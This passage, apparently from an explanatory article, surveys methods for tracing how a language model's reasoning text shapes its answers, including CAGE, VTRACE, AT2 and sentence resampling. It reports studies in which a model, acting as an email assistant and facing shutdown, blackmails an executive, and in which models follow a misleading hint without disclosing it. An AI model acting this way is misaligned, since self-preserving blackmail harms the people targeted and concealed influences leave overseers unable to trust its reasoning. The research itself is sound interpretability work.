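| Image | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.578 | 0.631 |
| Image | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.362 | 0.327 |
| Image and text | Insertion | 0.470 | 0.610 |
| Image and text | Deletion | 0.273 | 0.187 |

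This is clear evidence that the sum helps on this test, but probably not because it captures how changing the input would rewrite the reasoning. The log-likelihood of a fixed response is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the original response words before it, and changing an input token can't change those words. If the direct links measured the full effect of each input token on each response token, adding them up would be enough, and longer paths would only distort the total.

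More likely, VTRACE's direct links miss influence that passes through the vectors at intermediate positions. Those vectors change when the input changes, even though the words at those positions stay the same. If this explanation is right, the sum corrects for mixing inside the model, and the results are little evidence of what would happen if the model wrote something else.

### AT2 on reasoning text

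Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. They used 400 examples from a reading comprehension dataset and 400 from a set of opinion questions on global issues. They masked some of the sources, which were tokens or sentences in the model's reasoning and in any accompanying document, and measured the probability of the original final response. As in the tests on documents alone, AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as methods that run many ablations on every example.

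AT2 covers only one step, from the reasoning and the document to the response. It does not trace the reasoning back to the parts of the document that produced it. A passage the model read once and restated in its reasoning could get a score near zero, which would be correct for this test because the restatement remains after the passage is ablated. But the low score would not mean that the answer never depended on the passage.

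### Resampling the reasoning

Measuring total effects requires the model to write its reasoning again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 solutions to difficult maths problems by DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, with an average of 144 sentences each. At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from the text before it. They then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning:

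$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A\mid S_i)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is the one the model wrote in its place, $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers in the two cases, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that carried out calculations.

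One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer jumps. An older method, which interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, does not detect this effect, because the sentence contains only a plan and improves the answer only if the model can carry it out.

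Bogdan and colleagues also measured effects while keeping the text fixed. They blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence and recorded how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. They call this the direct effect, although blocking attention also alters the vectors of the sentences in between. These effects correlated positively with the resampling effects in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where less text can intervene.

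They consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Comparing two independent sets of continuations would show how much of the gap is noise. Until that is measured, 0.20 is a reason not to assume that a map that predicts effects on fixed text will also predict what happens when the model rewrites its reasoning.

Attention weights matched the effects of resampling sentences about as well as blocking attention did. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and the attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation of 0.22 with how much resampling that sentence affected later text. Bogdan and colleagues warn that a sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives.

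### When a removed step comes back

A model can restore a reasoning step that an experimenter has removed, much as later components can compensate for an ablated head. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the later reasoning. They studied responses that resorted to blackmail in a scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

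After a single removal, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. With repeated removal, sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects, while statements about self-preservation had almost none and were easy to eliminate. But the repeated procedure keeps only continuations in which the removed content never returns. If a response never mentions threatening the executive again, the model probably took a different course, so part of the measured effect may come from selecting such responses.

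The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other responses barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail completely. The model often ignored or overrode text that did not fit. Replacing sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as in the CAGE tests, is an even less natural edit.

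Another of their experiments isolates the influence that passes through the generated text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each, they took a response that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

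The hint had influenced which facts and arguments appeared in the reasoning, and those continued to influence the answer after the hint was removed. If an experimenter deleted the hint but kept all the reasoning, the answer would probably hardly change, and the hint would look irrelevant. The 40 cases show that this can happen, but they don't show how often, because Macar and colleagues chose questions where the hint had an effect.

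They also estimated how much of the bias in judging job applications passes through the written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B assessed the same résumé under different names, the sentences it wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in how it judged Black female and white male candidates. This figure comes from a regression, not an intervention, so the sentences may partly reflect a preference that would have affected the decision anyway.

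The table shows what each test changed and whether the model could write new text:

| Test | What changes | Reasoning text | What the experimenters measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | Prompt sentences | Fixed | Probability of the original output |
| VTRACE | Image and question tokens | Fixed | Likelihood of the whole response |
| AT2 | Parts of the reasoning and document | Masked in part, never rewritten | Probability of the final response |
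| Blocking attention, Bogdan and colleagues | Access to one reasoning sentence | Fixed | Predictions in later sentences |
| Resampling, Bogdan and colleagues | One reasoning sentence | Rewritten from that point | Final answers and later sentences |
| Deleted hint, Macar and colleagues | The hint in the prompt | First part fixed, the rest rewritten | Share of suggested answers |

### Why summing paths can work here

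Summing paths between layers favours early tokens because they have more paths to the answer. CAGE avoids this bias among prompt sentences because they have no links to each other. A path from a prompt sentence can go through any selection of the generated sentences, so with $n$ of them before the answer, every prompt sentence has $2^n$ paths, regardless of its position. If all the links into each generated sentence were equal, all prompt sentences would get the same score. Normalization alone would not ensure this, since rollout's rows also add up to one.

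The bias returns if we use the same graph to rank the reasoning steps. With equal links, the chance that the backward walk visits the sentence at position $j$ is $1/j$. After a prompt of ten sentences, the first reasoning step would score 1/11 and the ninetieth would score 1/100, regardless of what they say. A map that highlights early planning sentences therefore needs a control for position.

VTRACE does link prompt tokens to each other, but it multiplies two sums. One covers the paths from a token to the target, which favours early tokens, and the other covers the paths that reach the token, which favours late ones. If every link has strength $w$, the score of token $r$ for a target at position $t$ is

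$$(1+w)^{r-1}\times w(1+w)^{t-r-1}=w(1+w)^{t-2}$$

The position $r$ cancels out. The price is that a token also gets credit for information it merely passes on.

Another advantage of paths through text is that people can read and replace the sentence at each intermediate point. An experimenter can use separate interventions to measure how a prompt sentence affects a reasoning step and how that step affects the answer. Rollout's links, by contrast, are attention weights, which may not measure any effect.

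The sum can be wrong even when every link is accurate. If the model would have reached the same answer by a different argument, removing a strong path doesn't change the answer, and a product of links cannot capture this. In that case, the 0.82 in the river example would greatly overstate the total effect.

The tests of CAGE, VTRACE and AT2 did not compare their scores with what happens when the model rewrites its reasoning, which is the main situation that path sums are supposed to describe. An experimenter could test this by replacing one prompt sentence at a time with a natural alternative, sampling many new responses, and measuring the change in the final answers. They would then rank the prompt sentences by that change and compare the ranking with those from path sums, direct links to the answer, and direct links added up over the whole response. For a prompt of 20 sentences, with 100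 samples per sentence and responses as long as those in the maths experiments, the model would generate about 8.4 million tokens. That is too much for routine use, but feasible for testing a map on a few dozen prompts.
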